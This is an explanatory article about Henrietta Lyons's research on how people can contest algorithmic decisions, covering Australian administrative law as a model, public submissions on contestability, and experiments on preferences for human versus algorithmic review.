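# Henrietta Lyons and her research on contesting algorithmic decisions

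## Lyons's career and the problem she studies

Henrietta Lyons researches human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how those systems affect them. She has legal training, has worked in Australian government departments and agencies, and did her doctoral research at the University of Melbourne. She studies how people can challenge decisions that algorithms make about them, and what kind of review they want when they do.

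Lyons studies algorithmic decisions, meaning decisions about people that a computer system makes, or that a human makes using its output. Courts, employers and lenders use such systems in sentencing, hiring and loan applications. For example, a judge or manager may decide using a system's score or recommendation. The best-known legal right to contest does not cover some of these human decisions.

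### The Houston teachers

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) introduce the problem in *Designing for Contestation* with an example from Texas. The Houston Independent School District evaluated its teachers with the Education Value-Added Assessment System, a statistical method for predicting academic growth, and went on to terminate some teachers' contracts. A private company had designed the method and would not release the source code or the methodology, which were its trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, sued, arguing that the district had violated their constitutional right to due process, the American guarantee of a fair procedure before the state deprives someone of life, liberty or property. Lyons and her co-authors report that the argument succeeded because the teachers lacked sufficient information to "meaningfully challenge" the loss of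 their jobs.

In Lyons's vocabulary, the teachers were decision subjects, the people a decision affects. The term is useful because "user", the usual term in computing, would refer to the district. The teachers had no part in choosing or operating the system, but they could lose their jobs because of its output.

The teachers lacked contestability, which Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) define in *Conceptualising Contestability* as the ability to contest decisions. The Houston case shows why permission to object is not enough. A teacher who suspects an error in her score may be free to say so, but without knowing what data were used or how the method turned them into a score, she cannot identify a specific error, and whoever hears her complaint has nothing to check.

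Even people who know what was decided may find that they have no effective way to challenge it. Lyons and her co-authors cite a survey by Sarah Myers West, who asked 519 social media users about the removal of their content. Most of the platforms allowed appeals. The 230 respondents who had appealed described missing instructions, appeals that brought no reply or resolution, and no way to reach a human being. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no answer. These are users' own reports, and losing a post is less serious than losing a job. But unlike the Houston case, the survey isolates the problem of an appeal process that exists but does not work for many people.

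In Lyons's later papers, a review process is the procedure for reconsidering a challenged decision. In an internal review, the body that made the decision reconsiders it. In an external review, a separate body does so, such as an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Algorithms add a new choice, since the reviewer could be another algorithm, or even the same one run again. In a human review, a person reconsiders the decision.

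The design of this procedure matters partly because people judge procedures as well as results. Psychologists distinguish procedural fairness, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, from the fairness of the outcome. In a second workshop paper, in *Fair and Responsible AI*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) drew on that research to argue that offering a legitimate way to contest a decision improves people's view of the procedure, and can also affect whether they accept the result and what they think of the organisation behind it. People see an appeal to the original decision-maker as less fair than an appeal to a new one. This evidence largely concerns human decision-makers, and Lyons later ran experiments to study how far it carries over to algorithms.

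### Two uses of one word

"Contestability" has a second meaning in computing. In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues wrote about designing contestability into machine-learning tools for mental health. They meant that expert users who work with a system's output ought to be able to explore it, question it and give it feedback, so that the eventual decision is better. In the first workshop paper, Lyons and colleagues used the word for that line of work and called their own aim "designing for contestation", which meant giving decision subjects the means to appeal. They doubted that decision subjects should always interact with the system themselves. By the second workshop paper they were also using "contestability" for a decision subject's ability to contest a decision, and Lyons has continued to use it in that sense.

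A clinician who can overrule a program's suggestion has a contestable tool, but the patient may have no way to dispute the clinician's decision. An organisation could also run a good appeals office for decisions that come from a system nobody inside can question.

*From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more widely still, with "contestable AI" meaning systems that are open and responsive to human dispute throughout their lifecycle. Lyons was one of the twelve organisers of the workshop that the paper announced, for a conference in Costa Rica in November 2024. The organisers wanted to look beyond individual outputs to all the work behind an AI system, from extracting materials and collecting data to human oversight. On that view, residents who protest against a new data centre may also be contesting AI. But when many firms and people have contributed to a system,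 it is hard to know who is responsible for answering a challenge. Lyons's own studies stay closer to the Houston situation, in which one person asks somebody to reconsider one decision.

### The right to contest in European law

The legal provision Lyons cites most directly is Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and a right to human intervention. Lyons and colleagues summarise the right to contest as applying to decisions made through solely automated processes.

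That limit excludes more decisions than it may seem to. If a program rejects a loan application and no person takes part, the applicant can invoke the right. If a bank employee considers a program's score before refusing the loan, the applicant may have no claim, even if the score largely determined the refusal. Whether the applicant has a claim then depends largely on how much consideration the employee actually gave the case. The Houston district was outside European law, but its case illustrates the difficulty because a statistical method produced the scores and the school district ended the contracts.

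The same boundary persists in recent British legislation. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains Article 22C of the United Kingdom's version of the regulation, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. A person subject to a significant, solely automated decision based on personal data has a right to information about it, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Huq is concerned with public authorities, where an official may sign what a machine has recommended and the person affected then lacks this specific right to contest, although other law can still apply to the official.

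Lyons's definition of the problem is therefore wider than the European right, and this seems the better choice for her purposes. A dismissed teacher needs reasons and a reviewer just as much whether or not a manager glanced at the score first. But the wider definition groups together decisions in which human involvement varies greatly, so a procedure that suits one may be excessive for another.

By 2020 the ethics guidelines of a European expert group, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Australian government all included the ability to challenge AI decisions. Lyons and colleagues observed that neither these guidelines nor Article 22(3) gave designers any guidance on building a system that people can contest. A company that accepted the principle would still have to decide who could appeal, what they could see and who would hear the appeal. Lyons studied these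 choices in her doctoral research.

### From government work to a doctorate

Lyons already had experience of an older system for disputing official decisions when she began this research. The main evidence for this is the first workshop paper, written for a meeting in Austin in November 2019. In it, Lyons and colleagues say they chose Australian administrative law, the body of law that holds government decision-makers to account, partly because she knew the country's legal system and had experience in "a variety of government departments and agencies". She also used her legal training to select the features of that law that help or hinder a person who wants to contest a decision. The paper does not name the agencies or her law qualification, and it gives no dates for the work.

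That background shaped her research. Lyons began with the procedure around a decision (notices, reasons, reviewers and remedies) and asked which of these an algorithmic decision would need. Someone who starts from machine learning may instead see an unexplained score as a technical fault and try to make the model easier to interpret.

Lyons did her doctoral research in the University of Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems, under Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso. In the two workshop papers, she acknowledged an Australian Government Research and Training Program scholarship, a Google Travel Scholarship and a scholarship from the Melbourne School of Engineering's Ingenium programme. The Australian Research Council partly funded the research through Discovery Grant DP190103414, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: A Human-Centred Approach*.

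The grant's title points to Miller's field, explainable AI, which seeks ways to make a system's outputs understandable to people. According to the University of Queensland's *Professor Tim Miller*, he also works on tools that support human decisions, and he draws on cognitive science as well as machine learning. He was a professor of computer science at Melbourne before moving to Queensland. His field offered Lyons a possible answer to the secrecy in the Houston case. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. A loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval, and could then check whether the bank had the right income on file without anyone disclosing the model's inner workings.

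Lyons gave this technical work a purpose it had mostly lacked, which was to help people contest decisions. In the first workshop paper, she and her co-authors noted that few researchers had proposed this as a goal for explanations. The goal affects what an explanation should include, because one that persuades people to trust a system could leave out the weak points that someone preparing an appeal would want to find.

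Velloso's field is human-computer interaction. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Eduardo Velloso* lists a doctorate from Lancaster University, an honorary professorial fellowship in the School and a 2019 best paper award from CHI, a leading conference in the field. Research Link Australia, a national research database, also lists him under information systems and computer-human interaction. According to the University of Melbourne's *Human-Computer Interaction*, the School's group in this area uses both qualitative and quantitative methods. Lyons's research does too, as she began with a close reading of public submissions and went on to experiments. Judging by the three researchers' fields, Lyons can reasonably be credited with the legal frame, Miller with the link to explanation and Velloso with expertise in studying how people respond to technology, though they wrote together for years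 and will not have divided the work so strictly.

Lyons also had a graduate research project at the university's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, whose leaders came from computing and law. Miller was its founding co-director. Jeannie Marie Paterson, whom the Broad Institute's *Jeannie Marie Paterson* describes as its founding director, is a professor of consumer protection and technology law. The project's title concerned explanation, but in *Developing human-centred explanations for decisions made using AI*, Lyons described its purpose in terms of contesting decisions. She wrote that because many AI systems hide their decision-making, people struggle to understand why a decision went against them and so cannot meaningfully contest it. She wanted to find out how designers could enable them to do so.

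In August 2024, the short biography in the workshop paper by Balayn and colleagues still described Lyons as a PhD candidate at the School, interested in putting contestability into practice and in how people perceive different appeal processes. Miller's undated page *Students* now lists her among his completed PhD and MPhil researchers, with "Contestability of automated decision-making" as her topic and Velloso as co-supervisor. The page does not give her thesis title or the year of her degree, and neither document names a position she has held since.

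### Main publications

Lyons wrote most of her publications with Miller and Velloso. The three also wrote an article for general readers, published on 24 November 2021 in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine. They ended it by calling for systems that reduce the need to contest decisions at all (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021). The research papers below, and their years, are taken from *Henrietta Lyons*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The first two are from workshops in 2019 and 2020.

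- 2021: *Designing for Contestation: Insights from Administrative Law*
- 2021: *Fair and Responsible AI: A Focus on the Ability to Contest*
- 2021: *Conceptualising Contestability: Perspectives on Contesting Algorithmic Decisions*
- 2022: *What's the Appeal? Perceptions of Review Processes for Algorithmic Decisions*
- 2023: *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review*
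- 2023: *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*
- 2024: *From Stem to Stern: Contestability Along AI Value Chains*
- 2025: *Diametrically Opposed Attributes? Review Process Preferences and Priorities When Contesting Algorithmic Decisions*

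## What administrative law and public submissions say about contesting decisions

Lyons began her research by examining how Australian law lets people dispute official decisions. She then read what organisations and individuals had told the government about a proposed principle on challenging AI.

### Australian administrative law as a model

In their 2019 workshop paper, Lyons and colleagues proposed that designers borrow from administrative law. Government officials decide who receives welfare, a visa or a licence, largely out of applicants' sight. People who receive an unfavourable algorithmic decision are in a similar position to these applicants, because the outcome matters to them and they cannot see how it was reached. Australia had refined its procedures for contesting government decisions over about forty years, so designers could build on them.

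Lyons picked out seven features of this law that help or hinder a person who wants to contest a decision, and the paper pairs each with questions for designers. In a merits review, the reviewer reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy to find the right decision, while in a judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision-maker acted lawfully.

| Feature | Australian administrative law | Question for an algorithmic decision |
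|---|---|---|
| Standing | A person generally has to show that the decision affected her, and the main tribunal of the time could review only decisions that legislation opened to it. | Who may contest, and which decisions? |
| Fair hearing | Best practice is to warn her of a likely adverse decision and let her respond. | Does she need a hearing, and what would count as one? |
| Notice | The agency tells her the decision and how to start a review. | How will she hear of the decision, and through what interface can she contest it? |
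| Statement of reasons | On request, she receives the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons. | What would such a statement look like for an algorithm, especially an opaque one? |
| Avenues of review | Internal merits review usually comes first. External merits review and judicial review are also available. | Would a human or an algorithm do the review, and would an algorithm just repeat itself? |
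| Grounds | A merits reviewer can reconsider the whole decision, but a court considers only its lawfulness. | Can she dispute the inputs, the training data and the decision rules, or only the output? |
| Remedies | A merits reviewer can make a fresh decision. A court can only order the original decision-maker to do so. | Can someone decide again without an input that was wrong? |

Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a home loan because her credit file still shows a $20,000 car loan she has repaid. Administrative law does not govern private banks, so here it serves only as a model for contesting the decision.

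The applicant has standing under any sensible rule, because the bank refused her. It is less clear whether her partner, who was going to live in the house, has standing too. A fair hearing would come before the refusal. The bank could tell her that the car loan was counting against her and give her a week to reply, and she could send proof that she had paid it off. That might settle the matter without an appeal. But an automated lender has more reason to skip this step than any other, because lenders automate largely to give quick answers.

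If the bank still refuses her, it has to tell her and explain how to ask for a review. Australian privacy law will soon require something weaker. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, from 10 December 2026 organisations may have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. This can apply even where a person makes the final decision. But this applicant would not learn from a general policy on a website that the car loan was the problem.

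A statement of reasons would set out the bank's findings (the applicant's income, her spending and a $20,000 car debt), the evidence for them (the credit file) and the reasoning (the repayments would take too much of her income). Lyons and colleagues doubted that an opaque system, or a person using one, could easily produce all this, but they thought a counterfactual explanation might be enough for some disputes. For example, if the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan without the car debt, she knows what to dispute.

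She then asks the bank for an internal review. If the bank runs the same system on the same credit file, it will presumably refuse her again, so a useful reviewer has to consider her proof of payment and correct the record. If the bank will not do this, she needs an outside body, and her case could depend on what that body may consider. A merits reviewer would ask whether she owes the money and could approve the loan. A reviewer with a court's narrower task might find that the bank had followed its procedure, since it had consulted the credit file as its rules required. That reviewer could at most order the bank to decide again, and the bank might then refuse her a second time.

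Even a fully successful appeal would correct only the applicant's own loan decision. If the credit agency had failed to record thousands of repayments, or if the model scored some groups of applicants unfairly, her appeal might reveal neither problem. Under Australian law, other bodies, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, can investigate faults across many decisions. Lyons and her co-authors suggested that independent audits could serve a similar purpose for algorithms.

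The table is best read as a checklist. Lyons chose the features informally, and the questions came from brainstorming. She and her co-authors acknowledged this and planned to refine the list through formal coding and expert interviews. The paper does not test whether people who receive a statement of reasons contest decisions more successfully, or whether a lighter procedure would serve them equally well. Lyons and her co-authors did not claim that every decision needs all seven features. They expected simpler procedures to be enough in some cases, and thought that algorithms might need features that the law lacks.

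The Australian Government now gives similar advice to its own agencies, for which administrative law is binding rather than an analogy. Its *Contestability* advises agencies to notify people when AI has materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and to explain how they can challenge it. That covers cases where a system only recommends a decision to an official, which the European right to contest may not reach. It also advises them to ensure that using AI does not narrow anyone's existing review rights, and that a staff member can answer a court's or tribunal's questions about the action.

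According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and reported in January 2026 that only four disclosed doing so. By July the government had asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for regulating automated decisions in federal agencies. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, wants legislation that guarantees transparency, human override of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. She introduced her bill on 7 September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

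### Contestation, contestability and recourse

The workshop paper's leading example does not fit very well into its division between appeals for decision subjects and tools that expert users can question. Tad Hirsch and colleagues were developing a mental health system that evaluated how psychotherapists delivered therapy, so the therapist was both the expert user and the person being assessed.

In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons and colleagues use "contestability" to cover both corrections made inside a system and appeals outside it. This broad sense is less precise, but it let them compare proposals from law and computing that had developed separately.

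One of these was "contestability by design", a term from the legal scholar Marco Almada. An appeal happens after a decision, when the harm may already have occurred. Almada wanted developers to prepare for disputes while building the system. They would involve a representative sample of its stakeholders and give decision subjects information and a way to object, perhaps through an interface. This consultation should expose some risks early and leave fewer decisions to contest.

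Another was recourse, which in ordinary legal use means righting a wrong, for instance through compensation. Berk Ustun and colleagues gave it a narrower technical meaning, a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs she can act on. Their software produces a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse the prediction. For the woman with the repaid car loan, the list might include reducing her debts by $20,000. This advice assumes that the bank's decision was correct, and she would have to pay off the same loan twice to follow it.

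Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano noticed this gap and added an appeal for decisions that rest on faulty or incomplete data. Lyons and her co-authors saw contestability as broader still. A list of changes is a kind of explanation, but the applicant also needs somewhere to object and a procedure for handling the objection.

### Principle 7 and the submissions

In April 2019 the Australian Government released a discussion paper with eight voluntary principles for ethical AI. As far as Lyons and her co-authors knew, it was the first such framework to make contestability a separate principle. Under the proposed Principle 7, when an algorithm "impacts a person", there "must be an efficient process" for that person to challenge its "use or output".

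The Australian Government published its final version, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), that November. Under Principle 7, people should have "a timely process" for challenging the "use or outcomes" of an AI system that "significantly impacts a person, community, group or environment".

The final wording is narrower in that the impact must be significant, but wider in that it covers groups and the environment. It also replaces "must" with "should". The accompanying text calls for accessible mechanisms, enough access to the algorithm's information and inferences to make a challenge effective, and appropriate human judgment in overseeing decisions that significantly affect rights. Several of these changes match what submitters had asked for, though that does not prove that the submissions caused them. Microsoft, for example, had wanted the principle to refer to the AI system instead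 of the algorithm.

The government received more than 130 written submissions by the end of May 2019, and 116 submitters agreed to publication. Lyons read all 116 of these submissions and noted the words used about challenging decisions. She then searched the submissions for "appeal", "recourse", "redress", "compensation", "Principle 7" and words beginning with "contest" or "remed". At least one of these terms appeared in 65 submissions, and the passages containing them were her data. Lyons coded the passages herself using reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which the researcher labels the content of each passage and gradually groups the labels into themes. She developed the labels from the text instead of fixing them beforehand.

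Of the 65 submissions in Lyons and colleagues' sample, 23 came from academics, universities and research institutes, 19 from companies, ten from industry associations and peak bodies, six from individuals, four from community organisations and three from government bodies. Some of these organisations were likely to end up running appeals against their own algorithms, so their expectations are worth knowing. But Lyons and her co-authors acknowledged that the sample does not represent the public. They were particularly concerned about the absence of people from vulnerable communities, whom algorithmic decisions often affect most.

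The study can therefore show the range of positions that informed people took in 2019, but not how common each position was, even among submitters, because it mostly uses words like "many" and "a couple" instead of counts. The discussion paper had also listed "avenues for appeal" among its suggested tools, which may have encouraged people to think of appeals.

Some submissions gave Lyons little to interpret. In the University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the whole comment on the contestability principle is "Support." Elsewhere the university asked for penalties for organisations that broke legal requirements, and for a timely, cost-effective remedy that did not involve litigation. Tim Miller, a co-author of Lyons's study, is listed as a contributor to the submission. This is unlikely to have affected the themes much, because the study covered 65 submissions and Lyons did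 the coding.

### What the submitters wanted

The submitters disagreed about why contestability matters. Some treated it as an end in itself, and a couple of these tied it to democracy, arguing that people should be able to challenge those with power over their lives. Others saw it as a means to something else. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University argued in a joint submission that it matters only as far as it contributes to accountability. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, described it as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy.

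Lyons and colleagues argued that contestability is hard for an organisation to avoid when it is a standalone principle. If it is just one way of achieving transparency, a company might publish an explanation of its decisions and decide that this is enough, without offering any appeal.

Australia has since moved away from treating contestability as a standalone principle. In the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which updates the principles for industry, contestability is part of a practice about understanding an AI system's impacts. Under the guidance, organisations should still create a process for affected people to raise challenges and receive responses, and developers should build in ways to understand, challenge and appeal decisions. Organisations should also study the challenges they receive for signs of wider faults, which begins to address the weakness of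 individual appeals.

Submitters differed on the purpose of contestability but agreed that it protects individuals. They described a power gap between the organisation that holds the data and the person it makes decisions about, and thought that opaque systems widened it. Many wanted legislation, because an organisation could ignore a voluntary principle without consequence. The Law Council of Australia doubted that proper contestability was possible without enforcement. Many submitters also asked for redress, such as a new decision or compensation. Some objected to leaving the whole burden on the people harmed, and also recommended audits and independent oversight. Lyons took this point further when she called contesting a last line of defence.

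Most submitters favoured existing procedures for contesting decisions. For government decisions, the Law Council suggested internal review, then an independent regulator, then a court; for private ones, it suggested internal dispute resolution, then a regulator. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists wanted complaints about medical care to stay with the existing health regulators and ombudsmen. National Australia Bank argued that the same rules on accountability and liability should apply to human and AI decisions. Only a few submitters considered new approaches. Deakin University thought people might need new institutions to challenge an algorithm's design, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, considered building due process into the systems.

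These answers overlap a good deal with the features in the 2019 table. The overlap only weakly confirms the table, because Lyons drew her list from existing law and many submitters drew their proposals from it too.

Lyons found three kinds of requirement in the submissions for a working system of contesting decisions. The policy has to be settled first. The discussion paper covered only challenges to an algorithm's use or output. Many submitters found this too narrow and wanted people to be able to contest the training data, the design or the part a human played. Submitters also asked who decides whether an impact is significant. Some favoured class actions because an algorithm may harm people for belonging to a group. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner supported letting people contest a system that might affect them in future. Submitters disagreed about internal review.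 The organisation using a system is usually best placed to reverse a decision, but Adobe warned that requiring reviews could burden small businesses.

A person contesting a decision has to learn of it and of her right to contest it, receive an explanation, find a way to request a review, and hear the result. None of the submissions described in any detail how she would request a review, not even whether by web page or letter. They were nearly as vague about the explanation, although Microsoft suggested fitting it to what each recipient needed to know.

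The last group concerned design. Submitters wanted a process that was clear, easy to reach and affordable, and several said the government should help people use it. They also wanted it to fit existing law and the setting of the decision. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, argued for a higher standard in government because people cannot switch to another provider.

### Doubts about the preference for human review

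Some submitters insisted that a person should conduct the review, and one claimed a right to have a human make every final decision. Lyons and colleagues were less sure, and suggested that the submissions showed some "humanity-fetishism", a term from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson for treating human decision-makers as unique and special.

They offered three explanations for the wider attachment to existing procedures. The procedures may be the best available, people may prefer what is familiar (psychologists call this the mere exposure effect), or people may have been unable to imagine anything else. Written submissions cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody asked the submitters to compare a human reviewer with a well-designed alternative.

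Many scholars hold that human review respects the dignity of someone whose life a decision may change. A person can also check that a model is working properly, and in 2021 Lyons and her co-authors added that computers could not yet solve problems within their own systems. Human decision-makers, including judges, can also be opaque and prejudiced, but institutions have had a long time to develop remedies such as written criteria, training and decisions by panels, whereas the faults of algorithms were less familiar.

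But human reviewers bring their own biases, take time and cost money. National Australia Bank worried that different people would decide the same case differently. Algorithms can also make decisions far faster than staff can review them. And a reviewer who regards the technology as more objective than people may defer to it instead of judging the case independently.

"Fetishism" seems too strong a word for some of these submissions. Thomas and Miller wanted a right to human review even when a human had already made the final decision with AI assistance. That looks more like a wish for a second opinion from someone who can be held responsible than reverence for human judgment.

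Almada had suggested an alternative: a trusted outside algorithm that could check whether a company had followed its own decision rules without exposing the company's trade secrets. This would catch a bank that applied its lending rules inconsistently, but it would not help the woman with the repaid car loan if the bank had applied its rules correctly to a false record, unless the outside system could also consider her evidence. Lyons and her co-authors expected automated reviews to face the same objections about dignity and fairness as automated decisions.

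Requiring a human reviewer also leaves most of the procedure undecided. The reviewer could check the input data, but might also have to examine how the algorithm works, or set its output aside and decide the case again. To decide it again, she would need to know which rules to apply and whether she may rely on the information the algorithm used. The submissions left these questions to whoever runs the review.

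## Experiments on the kind of review people want

In her experiments, Lyons had people choose between review processes to see what they preferred and how strongly. Someone writing to the government can ask for a reviewer who is human, quick, independent and cheap without saying which matters most, but an organisation that sets up a review process usually has to trade these qualities off against each other.

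### Why the design of an appeal matters

Lyons and colleagues had argued in their 2020 workshop paper that the design of an appeal affects how fair people find it, so an organisation needs to do more than offer one. Besides the preference for a new decision-maker on appeal, they drew on the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's point that people see procedures as less fair when they take a lot of time, money or effort. They also cited an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among a group, and participants saw the outcome as fairer when they could correct or appeal it.

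These wishes are hard to satisfy all at once. A court provides a new decision-maker, but it is slow and expensive, and Lyons and her co-authors warned that appeals against decisions made at scale would overwhelm courts already under pressure. People could instead contest a decision directly through an interface to the AI system, which should be quick and cheap, but the researchers thought its novelty and lack of human contact might make it seem unfair. To choose between these designs, an organisation would need to know how much speed people would give up to have a human reviewer.

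Psychologists explain differently why people care about procedure. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who wrote an early book on the subject in 1975, thought that people want control over a procedure because it helps them get the outcome they want. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler emphasized respect more. On their account, a person who gets a hearing learns that the authority takes her seriously, and she values this even if she loses.

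Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites several experiments that support Lind and Tyler. In 1977 Robert Folger found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind and colleagues later found that having a say made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the decision. Other research suggests that procedural fairness matters most to people whose outcome was unfavourable, a group that includes nearly everyone who appeals.

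If people want a hearing only to improve their chances, an algorithm that reliably corrected errors could replace it. But if a hearing also shows respect, some people would still feel badly treated by that algorithm.

### How a choice-based conjoint experiment works

In a choice-based conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of features, and often have to accept something they dislike to get something they want. If a researcher simply asked whether they would like a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to put their case, most would presumably say yes to all three.

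Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hundred people imagine a bank has refused them a loan. Each makes four choices between two ways of reviewing the refusal. The reviewer is either a person or an algorithm, the applicant either can or cannot present her case, and the answer takes either one week or two months. The researcher combines these features at random. One choice might be between a person who hears the applicant and answers in two months, and an algorithm that answers in one week without input from her.

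Someone who picks the review by a person in that pair gives up about seven weeks, but the researcher cannot tell from one choice whether she did it for the person or for the hearing, so the method needs many choices. After 400 choices, the participants have seen 800 descriptions of a review, and each version of each feature has appeared in 400 of those descriptions. The researcher counts how often people chose the descriptions containing each version.

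| Feature | Version people chose more | Version people chose less | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One week: 260 of 400 (65%) | Two months: 140 of 400 (35%) | 30 points |
| Reviewer | Person: 248 of 400 (62%) | Algorithm: 152 of 400 (38%) | 24 points |
| Hearing | Can put her case: 236 of 400 (59%) | Cannot: 164 of 400 (41%) | 18 points |

The weight is the difference between the two percentages. Because the researcher combined the features at random, descriptions with a human reviewer offered a quick answer about as often as descriptions with an algorithm did, so speed cannot explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues call the weight the average marginal component effect, the mean change in the chance that people choose an option when one version of a feature replaces another. They use a regression to estimate the effects of all the features at once, but the idea is the same.

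In the example, people prefer a human reviewer but care more about speed. A survey that offered only a choice between a human and an algorithm would not show this. If neither review includes a hearing, a one-week review by an algorithm would do about six points better than a two-month review by a person.

The weights also depend on which versions the researcher chose. If the slow review had taken ten days instead of two months, time would probably have had less weight, and the reviewer might have been the most important feature, even if people's preferences were the same. So it makes little sense to say that people care more about speed than about human review in general.

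As Wang and colleagues point out, the average weight reflects how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer. A positive weight therefore does not mean that most people share the preference. If most people slightly prefer a human reviewer but choose mainly on other features, while a minority always chooses the algorithm, the average could favour the algorithm against the majority's preference.

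### The 2022 study on reviewers, participation and speed

*What's the Appeal?* (2022), which Lyons wrote with Senuri Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso, examined who reviews the decision, how they review it and how long the review takes. People preferred human review, the ability to participate and a timely outcome.

This partly supports the submitters who had insisted on a human reviewer. But in their summary of the study, Wang and colleagues report that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the reviewer's identity. As in the invented example, people can want a human reviewer but care more about other things.

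A legal right to human intervention guarantees only one of the things people wanted. For example, the bank that refused the woman a loan over a car debt she had repaid could pass her file to an employee who reads it without contacting her and replies two months later. She would have had a human review but no opportunity to send her proof of payment, and the employee would probably repeat the mistake. An online form that accepted her proof and corrected the file within a day would let her participate and get a fast result without a human reviewer.

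The 2022 results make that form look more promising than Lyons and her co-authors had expected in 2020, when they worried about the lack of human contact. But the results do not establish that people would choose it. The weights show how much each feature matters on average, and features may also affect one another. For example, people may think taking part in a review is worthwhile only if a person conducts it, in which case the form would lose much of its advantage. Testing this would require a direct comparison between the form and a reasonably quick human review.

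Participation also tends to slow a review down, because someone has to invite the applicant's evidence, give her time to send it and then consider it. A bank that read the results as three separate instructions could easily find it impossible to follow them all. It would be more useful for the bank to ask how much delay its customers would accept for a chance to put their case, and the answer may differ between a mortgage with a deadline and a credit card.

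### The 2023 study on desire for control

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they want control over the decision-making process to increase their chance of a favourable outcome. A human reviewer seems to offer more control than an algorithm because a human seems easier to influence.

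The theory is close to Thibaut and Walker's, and less flattering to human reviewers than the explanations Lyons had discussed in her study of the submissions. If it is right, people may want a human reviewer because they think a person is more likely to change her mind, even if they don't think that humans judge better or that human judgment shows more respect.

Lyons and her co-authors tested the theory in an online study and found that people with a greater desire for control had a stronger preference for human review. Desire for control is a personality trait that describes how much a person wants to make their own decisions and influence what happens to them.

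The result is what the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence than a conjoint weight because researchers can randomly assign whether an imagined review has a human reviewer, but not people's personalities. People who want a lot of control may also distrust computers more, or have had more success in persuading officials, and either could produce the same result. The finding also explains why some people prefer human review more strongly than others, but it explains less about why the preference is so common, since people with little desire for control may share it for other reasons.

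The study also found that people value interacting with a reviewer because it lets them exert influence and ensures that the reviewer understands their case. This helps explain why participation appealed to people in the 2022 study. But people don't always want both. A woman who sends her bank proof that she repaid a loan would be satisfied with any reviewer who understood the facts. An applicant with a weak case may hope that a sympathetic reviewer will make an exception.

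An organisation should help the reviewer understand the case, but it should be more careful about making the reviewer easier to influence, because a person who responds to good evidence may also respond to confidence, fluency or persistence. That would give an advantage to applicants who are used to dealing with institutions. In her study of the submissions, Lyons had already been concerned about people from vulnerable communities, and some of them could do worse in a review that depended on persuading the reviewer in conversation.

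A desire for better odds is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it does not account for Lind and colleagues' finding that people value having a say even when it comes too late to affect the decision. Wang and colleagues similarly found that job seekers did not value an appeal more when the hiring system made more mistakes. They also cite an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

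Dietvorst's participants seem to have wanted control, as Lyons's theory suggests, but they did not need much of it and it did not have to improve the result. This is consistent with a version of the theory in which people value control partly for its own sake. Researchers could test the theory by telling participants that the human reviewer must apply fixed rules without exception. If people want a human mainly because humans are easy to influence, their preference for a human reviewer should become much weaker. If it stayed as strong, there would have to be another reason for it, perhaps that people want to be respected or understood.

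### The 2025 study on university admissions

In October 2025 Lyons published *Diametrically Opposed Attributes?*, a study of how people want to contest an algorithmic decision about university admission. It covered five features of a review: the reviewer, independence, communication, the style of review and the cost. People consistently preferred human reviewers who make a fresh decision and communicate directly, and they preferred affordable reviews.

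The public submissions had left open what the human reviewer should do. Participants in the experiments wanted the reviewer to make a fresh decision on the application, which in Australian administrative law resembles merits review more than judicial review.

An example from admissions shows why. Suppose an algorithm rejects an applicant whose grades fell during a year of serious illness. It had the correct grades and applied its rule correctly, so a reviewer who only checked its work would find nothing wrong. A reviewer who made a fresh decision could consider the illness, which the algorithm may have been unable to do. Direct communication would also help, because the reviewer could ask the applicant when the illness began and whether they had any results from before it.

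But a fresh decision can be unfair to the thousands of other applicants whom only the algorithm assessed, some of whom may also have been ill. If the reviewer is more generous than the algorithm, the university rewards people for appealing, and when places are limited, a successful appeal may leave one fewer for somebody else. A person imagining her own rejection has little reason to think about this. The university could reduce the problem by giving reviewers the algorithm's criteria, letting them consider new evidence, and using what they learn to reconsider similar cases.

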